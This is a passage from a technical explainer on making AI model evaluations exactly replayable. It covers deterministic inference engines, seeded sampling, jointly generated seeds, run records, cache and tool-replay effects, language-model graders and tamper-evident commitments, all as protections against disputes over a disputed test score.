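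An engine is deterministic if the following holds for any two executions T₁ and T₂ under W, and any new requests r₁ in T₁ and r₂ in T₂:

if prompt(r₁) = prompt(r₂) and sampler₀(r₁) = sampler₀(r₂),

then viewᵣ₁(T₁) ≼ viewᵣ₂(T₂) or viewᵣ₂(T₂) ≼ viewᵣ₁(T₁)

Here sampler₀ is the sampler's starting state, including any seed, and ≼ means "is the same as, or is the beginning of". Two requests with the same prompt and starting sampler state must receive identical logits and tokens for as long as both are running. The definition allows one list to be the beginning of the other because one request may stop earlier.

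Batches, chunks and caches do not appear in the definition, so none of them may influence the output. A verifier replaying a run would therefore not have to reproduce the state of the batch, but would still need the same configuration, prompt and sampler state.

### Where the production modes fall short

Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this standard on one H200 GPU, using two small dense models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 4B. They ran each program with two attention kernels: FlashAttention 3, a widely used library, and a kernel written in Triton, a language for GPU programming. They counted a comparison as a match only if every bit of every logit agreed.

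The tests varied four things. The batch-composition test ran 32 prompts alone and then in batches of 2, 4 and 8, in different orders. The chunked-prefill test processed 18 prompts whole and then in chunks of various sizes. The prefill–decode test had the model generate 128 tokens, then fed that text back as a prompt and compared the logits at each position. The prefix-reuse test compared a prompt processed from scratch with the same prompt after another request had filled part of the cache.

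| Mode and attention kernel | Model | Batch composition (of 296) | Chunked prefill (of 90) | Prefill–decode (of 384) | Prefix reuse (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | Llama | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | Llama | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | Llama | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | Llama | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | Gemma | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
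| vLLM, Triton | Gemma | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | Gemma | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, Triton | Gemma | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

On Llama, vLLM's deterministic mode passed every test with both attention kernels, and SGLang's passed every test with FlashAttention 3. On Gemma, all four combinations of engine and kernel had mismatches in every category. The deterministic modes still generally helped. vLLM's ordinary mode matched on only 70 of the 296 batch comparisons for Gemma. But in the chunked-prefill test on Gemma, neither vLLM's deterministic mode nor its ordinary one produced any matches.

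The researchers traced some of the failures to specific choices in the software. In some of Gemma's layers, a token can attend only to a limited window of recent text. FlashAttention 3 uses the length of the longest text in the batch to decide whether it needs to enforce that window, which also affects how it divides the work. A short prompt can therefore produce different bits when it shares a batch with a long one. Cankaya found that the content of neighbouring requests had no effect in other models, but their length can affect the result in Gemma.

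SGLang's Triton kernels failed the prefill–decode test on both models because they use different numerical methods in the two phases, so setting a fixed split size cannot make their results match. vLLM's Triton kernel has a subtler problem with masked blocks. To avoid overflow, attention kernels track the largest score so far and scale the other scores relative to it. Depending on how the engine groups the tokens, vLLM's kernel sometimes processes a block in which every position is masked out. Such a block should have no effect, but it can change the stored maximum from minus infinity to zero, which alters the rounding of later steps.

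These failures matter most for evaluations with several turns or with tools. The server may keep the model's earlier response in the cache, or discard it and recompute it later as part of a prompt. If prefill and decode produce different bits, the next response can depend on how much free memory the server had.

The answers would not necessarily have changed as often as the logits did, because a single different bit anywhere in the logits counts as a mismatch, and most such differences are too small to change the chosen token. The prompts were also random token sequences, with lengths chosen to fall near boundaries where problems were likely. Qin and colleagues say that the mismatches are not necessarily bugs. vLLM's developers list Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3 as tested, and they say they left out the decode-versus-prefill test for one other model with windowed attention. An inspectorate that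 plans to rely on replay should therefore test its own combination of model, engine and attention kernel before the evaluation.

### Proving that an engine is deterministic

Tests can cover only some of the possible batches and cache states, so Qin and colleagues built their own engine, also called Vosti, with a machine-checked proof that it meets their definition. Like vLLM, it supports batching, chunked prefill and prefix reuse, but it chooses its kernels and their settings at startup, based only on the model and the deployment. If a setting is missing, the engine does not run, rather than searching for a fast one.

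The proof has two parts. The first covers the engine and uses Verus, a tool for checking proofs about Rust programs. It assumes that each kernel's result for a request depends only on that request's input, then shows that the engine always supplies the right input. This part does not deal with floating-point arithmetic.

The proof's central claim is that every cache entry equals the value the model would compute from the same text with an empty cache. The proof shows that this is true at the start and that each engine step preserves it, including steps that share, discard or recompute cached text. The logits for a request therefore depend only on W and the text so far, so two requests with the same prompt get the same first logits. If their samplers are in the same state, they also get the same first token. Their texts are then equal again, and the same argument applies to each later token.

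The engine finds prefixes it might be able to reuse by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of the text. Two different texts can have the same hash, so Vosti also compares the actual tokens before reusing a prefix.

The second part of the proof justifies the assumption about the kernels. A separate analyser reads their Triton code and uses Z3, an automated logic solver, to compare two calls to the same kernel. For matrix multiplication, it compares a row in a batch of any size with the same row processed alone. With tiles 128 rows high, for example, row 300 of a large batch falls in the third tile, but the same row processed alone falls in the first. The analyser checks that both calls start their running totals at zero, read the same inputs for that row and add the products in the same order. If they do, the totals stay equal at every step.

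For attention, the analyser must also account for blocks that only one of the two calls processes. Vosti's kernel leaves its stored values unchanged when a block is fully masked for a row, which avoids the problem in vLLM's Triton kernel. The proof can then treat those blocks as having no effect.

The engine and its model-execution code total about 14,000 lines, and the proof adds another 65,000. In tests on seven Llama and Gemma models, including Gemma 3 4B, all 5,488 comparisons matched bit for bit.

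The proof by Qin and colleagues still depends on several things it does not check: the compiler that turns Triton code into GPU instructions, the GPU, the analyser's translation of the code, and the step that carries results from the kernel proof into the engine proof. It also assumes that the values in attention are finite numbers, which the engine does not verify while it runs. If any of these assumptions fails, two runs could differ despite the proof, so the tests remain useful as evidence that the assumptions hold.

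Vosti also runs on only one GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models, which rules out most of the largest current models. To extend the proof to mixture-of-experts models, Vosti's developers would have to show that routing does not depend on the other requests in the batch, which is false in designs where tokens compete for places in an expert. An alternative is to leave the kernels as they are and control the batches. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a repeatable shape, so most kernels need only give the same result wherever a request sits in the batch.

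A deterministic engine can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues give the example of an engine that returns zero for every logit and always outputs the same token. It satisfies their definition without running the model. A subtler fault, such as an error in how the engine applies Gemma's attention window, could lower or raise a test score and would recur in every replay on the same software. In the 41% dispute, the owner could therefore accept that the inspectorate's 1,000 answers repeat exactly and still argue that the engine ran the model incorrectly. To answer that, the inspectorate would have to compare the engine's outputs with those of a trusted implementation, allowing for small rounding differences.

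## How can randomly sampled answers be repeated exactly?

An engine that reproduces its logits can also reproduce randomly sampled answers if the sampler uses the same random numbers each time. Those numbers come from a formula, so knowing the seed and how the software uses it is enough to regenerate them.

### Why tests use sampling at all

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, but it can hide much of what a model does. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens the logits 2.0, 1.9 and 0. The sampler converts logits ℓ into probabilities with the formula

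pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the three probabilities are 49.0%, 44.4% and 6.6%. Greedy decoding picks the first token every time, so a tester would never find out what the model writes after the second. A user at temperature 1 would get the second token almost half the time.

Testers of dangerous capabilities may also want several attempts at each item, because a user who fails once can ask again. On a deterministic engine, repeated greedy attempts would all produce the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues add a security reason for random sampling. If a provider knows that checks always use temperature zero, it can run the proper model for those requests and a degraded one for everything else.

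### From a seed to a token

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic function whose outputs look random. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes the one inside a sampler as a function of a seed and a counter. The same seed and counter always give the same number, so the seed fixes the whole list of random numbers in advance, but it does not affect the logits.

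There are two common ways to turn such numbers into a token. One is the inverse probability transform, which Rinberg and colleagues attribute to Hugging Face's library and to Ollama, a program for running models locally. It places the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws one random number u, and picks the token whose segment contains u. In symbols, it picks

the smallest t for which p₁ + p₂ + … + pₜ > u

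In the example, the segments end at 0.490, 0.934 and 1. If u is 0.6, the sampler picks the second token.

The other method is the Gumbel-max trick, which vLLM uses. It draws a separate random number rᵢ between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary and converts it into noise:

gᵢ = −log(−log rᵢ)

It then picks the token with the largest value of ℓᵢ/T + gᵢ. With this kind of noise, called Gumbel noise, each token is picked with exactly the probability pᵢ given above.

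Suppose the three random numbers are 0.477, 0.545 and 0.295, which give noise of about 0.3, 0.5 and −0.2. At temperature 1 the totals are:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Second | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Third | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The second token wins by 0.1. In a replay with the same seed, an error of 0.01 in any logit doesn't change which token wins. An error of 0.2 that raises the first logit makes the first token win with 2.5, but one that raises the second logit only widens the second token's lead. The smallest bf16 disturbance that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured, 0.0625, would be too small to reverse this choice, but one twice as large could reverse it.

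Sampling with a fixed seed is therefore sensitive to rounding, much as greedy decoding is. A rounding error can change the chosen token when the top two totals are nearly tied in Gumbel-max sampling, or when u falls close to the end of a segment in inverse transform sampling. The neighbouring segment may belong to an unrelated token, since the segments follow the order of the vocabulary.

A shared seed is not enough to repeat an answer exactly if the logits vary. When Karvonen and colleagues gave two set-ups the same seed without making their arithmetic identical, more than 98% of tokens agreed. That is useful for statistical checks, but at 98% per token, only about 13% of 100-token answers would match completely, assuming token matches are independent. An exact replay needs batch-invariant arithmetic (or a reproduced batch) as well as the same seed.

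### Tying the random numbers to the request

The engine also has to give a request the same random numbers every time it is run, regardless of what else the engine is processing. Suppose a server has one generator and uses its numbers in order. A test item running alone gets the first number for its first token and the second number for its second token. If another request joins, the two may alternate, and the item's second token gets the third number instead. The answer can then change even though the seed and the logits are the same.

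To avoid this, the random numbers must depend on the request and the position in its text. SGLang's developers replaced PyTorch's standard sampling function, which LMSYS describes as inherently nondeterministic under batching. The replacement computes Gumbel noise from a seeded hash, so the same logits and seed always give the same token. Each request can have its own seed.

vLLM does this in two different ways. vLLM's established sampler keeps a separate generator for every request that has a seed. Other requests cannot use up its numbers, but the numbers still come in sequence, so the generator's state has to be right at every token. The newer method is part of a rewrite described in vLLM's *Model Runner V2 Design Document*, whose developers say it is not yet feature-complete or rigorously tested. It stores no generator state at all. According to vLLM's code, the kernel combines the request's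 seed with the token's position to make a second seed, then combines that with each vocabulary entry's number to get rᵢ. The noise for the 305th token can be computed directly, without generating the noise for the first 304. If the server pauses a request and resumes it later, the noise is still the same.

Setting a seed is not always enough to repeat a sampled answer exactly. FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels that many servers use, accepts a different seed for each row of a batch. According to its documentation, the row number also feeds the generator, so two identical requests with the same seed can get different tokens if they are in different rows. vLLM switches from FlashInfer to its own PyTorch sampler whenever a request has a seed, because FlashInfer does not support a separate generator per request.

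The same seed also produces different noise in different samplers, so an exact replay needs the sampler's exact code as well as the seed. vLLM's developers added an option to compute the noise in 64-bit arithmetic because the lower-precision version misses some rare extreme values, which can change the chosen token. vLLM's *Reproducibility* guarantees repeatable results only on the same hardware and vLLM version.

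Evaluators should also avoid giving every request the same seed. In deterministic mode, SGLang uses 42 for any request that doesn't specify one, so ten attempts at one item without a specified seed would produce the same answer ten times. Different items could also get the same noise at the same positions, so their results might not be independent, although the standard-error formula assumes they are. Hashing a master seed with the item and attempt numbers is a simple way to give each attempt its own seed.

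### Features that use random numbers differently

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small draft model propose several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. The large model's sampler accepts or rejects each proposal so that the output keeps the large model's original probabilities. Ordinary decoding uses random numbers only to draw each token, while speculative decoding uses them to draw the draft tokens, to decide whether to accept them, and to draw a replacement after a rejection.

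With the same seed, the two methods therefore usually produce different texts, even though both sample from the same probabilities. Changing the draft model or the number of tokens it proposes can also change the text. If a server adjusts that number according to its load, the output again depends on traffic. SGLang applies a request's seed during speculative decoding only if its deterministic mode is on.

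Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding. They note that its many implementations would each need a slightly different verification method and might require extra recorded data. They also left out constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break a required output format. An inspectorate that needs a replay would do best to turn off speculative decoding, although the test will then run more slowly. Constrained decoding is easier to keep because the replay can apply the same format rules.

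### Seeds in commercial APIs

In November 2023, OpenAI introduced a seed parameter for two of its models but promised only a "best effort" at repeatability (*How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter*, 2023). Each response included a fingerprint identifying the combination of weights, infrastructure and settings that produced it, so users could tell when these had changed. In OpenAI's demonstration, five requests with seed 123 and temperature zero returned four different texts, all with the same fingerprint. The seed could not prevent this because there is no random sampling at temperature zero.

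OpenAI has since archived that guide. According to a reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, the seed parameter still worked for GPT-4.1, but only through the Chat Completions interface. Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI models it hosts also has an example with a seed.

Anthropic's API offers less control. LiteLLM, a tool that translates requests between providers, lists no seed among the settings it supports for Anthropic. Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, users can't choose the temperature either. OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, notes that the setting has no effect on that model, and Griptape's *anthropic_utils*, part of a programming library, treats every later Opus release the same way. An outsider therefore can't request greedy decoding or a repeatable sample from these models.

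None of these settings is enough for an exact replay. The verifier needs either the weights on a machine it can inspect or a developer willing to run a deterministic engine and disclose how its sampler uses the seed.

### Choosing a convenient seed

A recorded seed makes a run repeatable, but whoever chose it may have tried many others first. In the 41% dispute, suppose the model's typical score is 39%, below the 40% threshold, and the inspectorate wants a score above it. At the upper bound for noise, the standard deviation of a single run is √(0.39 × 0.61 / 1,000), or 1.54 points. One honest run has roughly a 10% chance of reaching 41%. If the inspectorate tries twenty seeds, the chance that at least one reaches 41% is

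1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The highest of twenty draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The inspectorate's best score would therefore average

39 + 1.87 × 1.54 ≈ 41.9%

The owner could likewise choose a seed that lowers the score. If the owner tried twenty seeds on a model that typically scores 41%, the lowest score would average about 38.1%, which is low enough to avoid the extra safeguards.

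A replay would not expose either party. Each of the twenty runs took place with the stated model and settings, so the reported one would match bit for bit.

These figures assume the maximum noise. If the items' chances of being answered correctly were spread evenly from zero to one, as in Miller's case, trying twenty seeds would shift the score by about 2.4 points on average instead of 2.9. Trying more seeds increases the shift only slowly. At maximum noise, a hundred seeds would shift the score by about 3.9 points and a thousand by about 5.

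A party can inflate a score far more by choosing a separate seed for each item. An item that the model solves 10% of the time has an 88% chance of passing at least once in twenty tries, so keeping the best attempt at every item could give a weak model a high score. Deriving all the seeds from one master seed by a published rule prevents this, because the party can't change one item's seed without changing the rest.

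Agreeing on a fixed seed such as 42 means neither party can choose it, but it makes the random numbers predictable. The owner could test slightly different versions of the weights with that seed and submit the one whose score suits it best. The inspectorate could do the same with the wording of the prompt template. Any choice that remains open after the seed is known can let a party try repeatedly for the score it wants.

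### A seed that neither side controls

The remedy is for both sides to generate the seed jointly after they have fixed everything else. They can do this with a coin-flip protocol. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses one for a different purpose, to generate random values that replace the port numbers, session IDs and similar fields in a data centre's network traffic. A party that chose these values itself could use them to hide messages.

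For an evaluation, the two sides would first commit to the weights, test items, prompts, settings, software and grading code. Each would then privately choose a long random number and publish a cryptographic hash of it, which fixes the number without revealing it. Once both hashes are public, both sides reveal their numbers, and each checks the other's number against its hash. The master seed is the XOR of the two numbers, which has a 1 wherever their bits differ and a 0 wherever they match. For example, the XOR of 1011 and 0110 is 1101.

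If at least one side chose its number at random, the resulting seed is random too, so neither side has to trust the other's generator. The commitments are necessary because without them, the side that revealed second could pick whichever number produced the seed it wanted.

The side that reveals second can still refuse to reveal its number. By then it knows the other number, so it can calculate the seed and, if it has the model and the test items, run the test privately before deciding whether to reveal. The agreement could set a deadline of a few minutes, which would be too short to run a large test, and could treat a refusal as a failed evaluation.

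A joint seed also doesn't stop a party from abandoning a run after seeing a bad result. It could claim that a GPU failed and ask for a new seed, which would again let it pick the best of several runs. Cankaya and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which a data centre operator disguises missing responses as hardware faults. Using data from Meta's training of Llama 3, they estimate about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, and they propose looking for suspicious failure rates. At that rate, a test that takes 100 GPU-hours would fail about once in 500 runs. Software crashes would make failures more common, but several failed runs in a row would still need an explanation.

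A better rule is to restart every failed run with the same seed. On a deterministic engine, the restart produces the same answers, so a dishonest party can't use it to get better ones, and an honest party loses only time. The engine must be batch-invariant. Otherwise, a party could rerun the seed with different batches, get different rounding errors, and keep the answers it preferred. If a test uses tools, they must also return the same results.

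Outsiders have less protection than the two parties, who both know how many seeds they have generated. A company could arrange five tests with a friendly auditor, each with a properly generated joint seed, and publish only one. Outsiders would learn of the other four only if the parties publicly registered every test before generating its seed and reported the outcome even if the run never finished.

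## What must be recorded for a run to be repeatable?

A seed fixes the sampler's random numbers, but the output depends on many other inputs, and an honest replay can fail because nobody wrote one of them down. The run record is the file that holds them all. Verma lists eleven groups of entries in what he calls the "exact-replay manifest", and a gap in any of them can cause a mismatch:

| Group | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
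|---|---|---|
| Model | A hash of the weight files | A model's name can stay the same while the files behind it change |
| Text handling | Tokenizer version and exact chat template (the text wrapped around each question) | The same question becomes a different sequence of tokens |
| Inputs | Raw prompts and item numbers | A reworded item looks like a change in the model |
| Software | Versions of the serving program, PyTorch, CUDA, driver and kernel libraries | An update brings kernels that add in a different order |
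| Hardware | GPU model, number of GPUs and division of work among them | The GPUs group their partial sums differently |
| Number formats | Formats of the weights and KV cache, and any quantization method | Values round differently throughout the model |
| Attention | The attention library and its settings | The longest sums in the model change their order |
| Cache | Whether reuse is on, what the cache held, and the order of requests | The server recomputes text that it originally reused, or the reverse |
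| Batches | Scheduler limits and the requests in each batch | The kernels split their sums differently |
| Sampler | Seed or generator state, temperature, length limit and stop rules | The same logits give different tokens, or an answer ends early |
| Grader | The rule for finding the answer, and the grading code or model | Identical answers get a different score |

Some details of the setup affect the output much more than others. Cankaya found that number formats and quantization mattered most, followed by the attention software and then the GPU model. When Verma replaced the attention library FlashAttention with FlashInfer, the text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts across three model families. In Cankaya's tests, major updates to the kernel libraries shifted the model's internal values by 1% to 5%, but one minor CUDA update changed nothing on an A100. Dividing the model's layers among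 two or four GPUs instead of running them all on one also changed nothing, because the GPUs only pass finished results to each other. It is safer to record all of these details, because it is hard to know in advance which changes are harmless.

Most of these entries stay the same throughout a run, so the inspectorate can record them once, but the batch changes from one generation step to the next. Verma warns that a label such as "continuous batching" is not enough to reconstruct the batches that occurred. Cankaya's solution is to record the batch size as one integer for each forward pass. A test that generates a million tokens needs at most about a million integers for decode, or 4 megabytes. For some models, batch size is not enough. Gemma's output can depend on the lengths of the other requests in the batch, and the output of a mixture-of-experts model that limits how many tokens each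 expert can process can depend on the contents of those requests.

The cache and batch entries are worth keeping even on an engine that meets Qin and colleagues' definition of determinism, because they would help explain a mismatch if the engine turned out to be faulty.

Verma distinguishes a manifest, which describes the conditions of a run, from a replay bundle, which adds the prompts, outputs, request and batch traces, random states and a complete image of the installed software. An exact replay may need the whole bundle. Verma recommends creating the manifest when the run starts, because a manifest reconstructed afterwards may omit the setting that changed the result.

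The record should also come from the settings the software actually used. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 recorded runs of AI agents on synthetic financial tasks and found several faults in the logs. For Anthropic's models, the logs gave the temperature as zero, but the program had never sent a temperature, so the models ran at the provider's default. Anyone who replayed those runs from the logs would have used the wrong temperature. The program also filled in a default decision when it could not find a valid one in an agent's answer, and the logs do not show where it did so.

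Software can catch some of these gaps before a replay begins. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for AI agents with an "exact" replay mode that will not start if a file's hash does not match, if the recorded software image is missing, or if the host's software versions differ and the user has not explicitly allowed the difference.

### Why the contents of the cache matter

The cache is easy to overlook because reusing stored results is supposed to save time without changing the answer. In the 80-episode tool-use experiment from *Same Request, Different Answer*, none of the 800 repeats differed with reuse switched off. The results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, running in the open-source program llama.cpp, show what happened with reuse switched on:

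| Comparison | Episodes that differed, 16-bit weights | Episodes that differed, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse off, run twice | 0% | 0% |
| Reuse on against reuse off | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| Reuse on, run twice | 20.0% | 77.5% |

A larger version of the experiment, with the episodes in ten random orders, gave figures similar to the smaller one's when comparing reuse on with reuse off, at 37.4% for 16 bits and 82.5% for 4 bits.

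The likely cause is that the server computed the cached replies one token at a time (decode) but recomputes them many tokens at once (prefill). In llama.cpp, the kernels for 4-bit weights also round intermediate values to 8 bits, so a tiny difference can become much larger when it changes how a value is rounded. Reusing the cache typically changed the gap between the top two logits by 0.028 at 16 bits and by 0.16 at 4 bits. When the researchers converted the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits and ran them through the 16-bit kernels, the share of episodes that differed fell from 81.9% to 33.4%, so most of the extra sensitivity came from the kernels rather than from the less precise weights.

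The last row of the table is more troubling for a replay because its two runs had identical settings. They differed because the second run started with whatever the first had left in memory. By default, llama.cpp keeps a second cache of whole conversations and chooses which one to reuse according to how similar its opening is to the new request. In a test of two back-to-back runs at 4 bits, 31 of 80 episodes differed with this second cache on and 1 of 80 with it off. The one episode that still differed with it off was the first, which had an empty cache in the first run and a filled one in the second.

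The server's output was a fixed function of the request and the cache, so restoring the cache to its earlier state made the outputs repeat. The researchers gave the server 100 mathematics problems four times each, twice with cache reuse and twice without, and put the cache into the same known state each time. For every problem, the two answers with reuse matched each other, as did the two without, in three separate sessions at each of four weight formats. The answers with reuse still differed from those without it on 2 of the 100 problems at 16 bits and 43 at 4 bits.

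For a disputed evaluation, the simplest solution is to turn off cache reuse, although this tripled the average time per request in this experiment. The inspectorate could instead start a fresh server and send the same requests in the same order, or overwrite the cache with a fixed text before each item. It should check that the method works, because llama.cpp's command for erasing the cache reported success but left the contents in place. The researchers noticed only because the server also reported how many tokens it had reused.

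Reuse had a small effect on scores. Across 1,300 comparisons on mathematics problems, it changed 20 grades, 13 from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. At that rate, reuse would change about 15 grades on a 1,000-item test, with a net shift of about 5 items, half the margin in the 41% dispute.

### What agents add to the record

When a model uses tools, the record must also include everything outside the model that can affect what it reads next. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging groups of AI agents, requires a replay to start from the same task, code and configuration, and to capture every model response, tool result, external input and scheduling decision that affects the run. Scheduling decisions matter when several processes work at once, because if two of them write to the same file, its final contents depend on which one finishes last.

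Clocks and web pages cause similar problems. A program that prints the date will print a different one in the replay unless the sandbox (the isolated computer on which the agent works) supplies the original time. A time limit can make the result depend on the machine's speed. The record should also contain the full text that the model received from each web page. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing models' forecasts, points out that a matching hash identifies the data supplied but does not show that anyone can retrieve the page again unchanged.

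Even a closed sandbox may not repeat exactly. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed agent runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They executed the agents' recorded code again in a fresh copy of the environment, without calling a model, and compared the printed outputs, the database changes and the grader's verdict with those of the original runs. With the declared settings, including the seed, 42 of the 71 replays matched on all three. When Liu and Lu also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched.

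Of the 29 mismatches under the declared settings, 25 came from login tokens, the temporary credentials that an app issues when a user signs in. The simulated apps chose the tokens' expiry times at random, which changed the printed text. In 24 of those 25 cases, the databases and the verdict still matched at the end, and the remaining case did not finish in time. In the other four mismatches, the outputs and verdicts matched, but the phone app's database contained different data. A check of the verdict alone would have accepted 70 of the 71 replays.

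Two environments can have matching databases and still be in different states. In one case, two replays agreed on everything Liu and Lu had checked, but their random number generators had reached different points. The same password-reset request then returned the same response in both replays but stored different data. A replay that resumes partway through a run would therefore need a snapshot of the whole environment, including its memory.

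The inspectorate should take the database snapshot before grading. When Liu and Lu exported the databases after the grader had run, ten of the 68 matching replays appeared not to match, because grading had caused the export to read from the wrong database.

### Replaying tool outputs or running the tools again

The verifier can either give the model the recorded tool outputs or run the tools again. These methods expose different kinds of manipulation.

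With recorded outputs, the verifier runs the model live, and the software looks up the original result each time the model calls a tool. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that finds the result by the tool's name and a hash of the arguments. Khatchadourian notes that calls missing from the record need an explicit rule. In an exact replay, the software should stop and report a mismatch. This method would expose a different model, an altered prompt or an answer that someone had edited afterwards, but not an invented tool result. If the inspectorate had inserted a false message that a program had passed its tests, the replay would give the model the same message and match the original run.

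Running the tools again can expose that message. The verifier starts from the saved sandbox, executes the recorded calls in order and compares the results with the record, as Liu and Lu did. This does not require the model, but even honest runs produce mismatches if the tools depend on the live internet, the time or unrecorded random numbers. A test that needs the web could use copies of the relevant pages saved in advance.

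Together the two methods can check the whole run. If the model produces the recorded first call and the tool returns the recorded first result, the model receives the same text before its second call, and so on to the end. A complete live replay from the same starting state would therefore give the same transcript. If a check fails, it also shows whether the discrepancy first arose in the model or in a tool.

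In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) tested what happens when every response comes from the record. They recorded six failures of AI agents, using simulated model responses, and then introduced faults into the code meant to stop the tools from taking an unsafe action. Tests that ran this code live caught every fault that let the recorded unsafe action through, while tests that took every response from the record caught none.

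The two sides also need to agree on what counts as a match. In one of Khatchadourian's configurations, an agent made the same final decision in all three attempts on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. Comparing only the decisions would miss most of these differences, so the two sides should compare the full transcripts, including the arguments and results of each call.

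### When the grader is a language model

Many tests ask for answers that a simple program cannot grade, such as essays or plans, so evaluators use a second language model to grade them. The grader's output can vary for the same reasons as the tested model's.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four such graders on Google's cloud platform, ten times each on the same answers, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%, depending on the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5%, but the rate was about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. These changes mostly averaged out in its overall scores, and its ranking of ten models stayed nearly the same from run to run.

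*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how much of the variation comes from sampling. Lowering the temperature from one to zero reduced the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

If a grader changes its verdict on 1% of 1,000 answers, ten verdicts change, which equals the margin in the 41% dispute. The changes would partly cancel, but the score could still differ even if the replay reproduced every answer. The grader therefore needs its own run record, with its weights, prompt, settings and seed, and, like the model being tested, should run on a deterministic engine.

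The record should also include the grader's full response and the code that extracts the verdict. In one of Ayyagari's early tests, the extraction code could not find a valid verdict in about 24% of Gemini's responses. An evaluator has to decide how to score such responses, and the record should include that decision.

### Keeping anyone from rewriting the record

A complete record is of little use if the party that keeps it can edit it after the dispute begins. Commitments prevent this. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines a commitment scheme as an algorithm that takes a message m and a random number ρ and returns a short value:

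com = Commit(m; ρ)

The commitment scheme must be hiding, meaning that com reveals nothing about m, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly find a different message that fits the same com. The random number matters when the message is easy to guess. If the inspectorate published a plain hash of a yes-or-no answer, anyone could hash both possibilities and see which matched.

Before generating the joint seed, the two sides commit to everything that is fixed in advance. The commitment to the weights is also useful after the test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes hashing the weights and inference code at the time of the evaluation and comparing that hash with one from the deployed model, so that a developer cannot have one model tested and release another.

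During the run, the inspectorate can link the entries of the record in a chain. If H is a hash function, entryₖ is the record of item k, including the answer and grade, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, then

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ entryₖ)

Each hash depends on all the entries before it, so if someone later edits item 12, h₁₂ and every hash after it change. The inspectorate sends each hash to the owner as soon as it finishes the item. If it sent only the last hash, at the end of the test, it could look at the score first and then rewrite all the entries. Each entry should include a long random number so the owner cannot work out the answers from the hashes.

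The entries can contain the logits as well as the text. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing commercial AI services, the server stores the logits for each token it generates and sends the user a commitment to them with the answer. The paper estimates that this takes about one kilobyte per token, even for the largest open models. A million-token test would add about one gigabyte to the record.

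*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a similar record for a language model used as a grader. The system hashes the submission, the full prompt with its marking instructions, and the model's output, then adds a timestamp from an outside authority. It signs the whole record inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or changing the data.

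A commitment shows that the record has not changed since the commitment was made, but the record could have been false from the start. If the inspectorate alters a prompt and then commits to the altered version, the hashes will all be valid. The owner can find the alteration by comparing the opened record with the agreed test. Detecting a run that was never recorded requires other evidence, such as an independent capture of the data centre's traffic.

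### Why the user of a closed API cannot build the record

Someone who tests a model through a company's API can save the prompts, requested settings and responses. Almost everything else in the run record is on the company's servers, including the weights, chat template, kernels, batches and cache. Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026), in *Randomness In Large Language Models*, conclude that exact reproduction is generally impossible through proprietary APIs. The causes they cite include rounding, the routing of tokens to experts, and unannounced model updates.

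Measurements on commercial services are consistent with this. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* (not the similarly titled cache study) reports 4,104 experiments with eight models and five API providers. With greedy decoding and fixed seeds, models behind APIs repeated their own outputs 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models the researchers ran themselves.

Public weights are not enough to make a run repeatable if someone else runs the model. Higton, Tucker and Barrie, in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, studied OpenRouter, which can send requests for the same model to different hosting companies. The user knows which weights were supposed to run, but the software and hardware may differ from one request to the next.

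Users can sometimes tell that a model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes an inexpensive test that repeatedly requests a single token and checks for shifts in the average log-probabilities. This test can reveal an update but cannot recover the old version. One of the models Ayyagari planned to use as a grader disappeared from the platform during the study. Only the provider can keep the weights and the rest of the record, and it has to start keeping them before the evaluation begins.

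## Does the replay need the same hardware?

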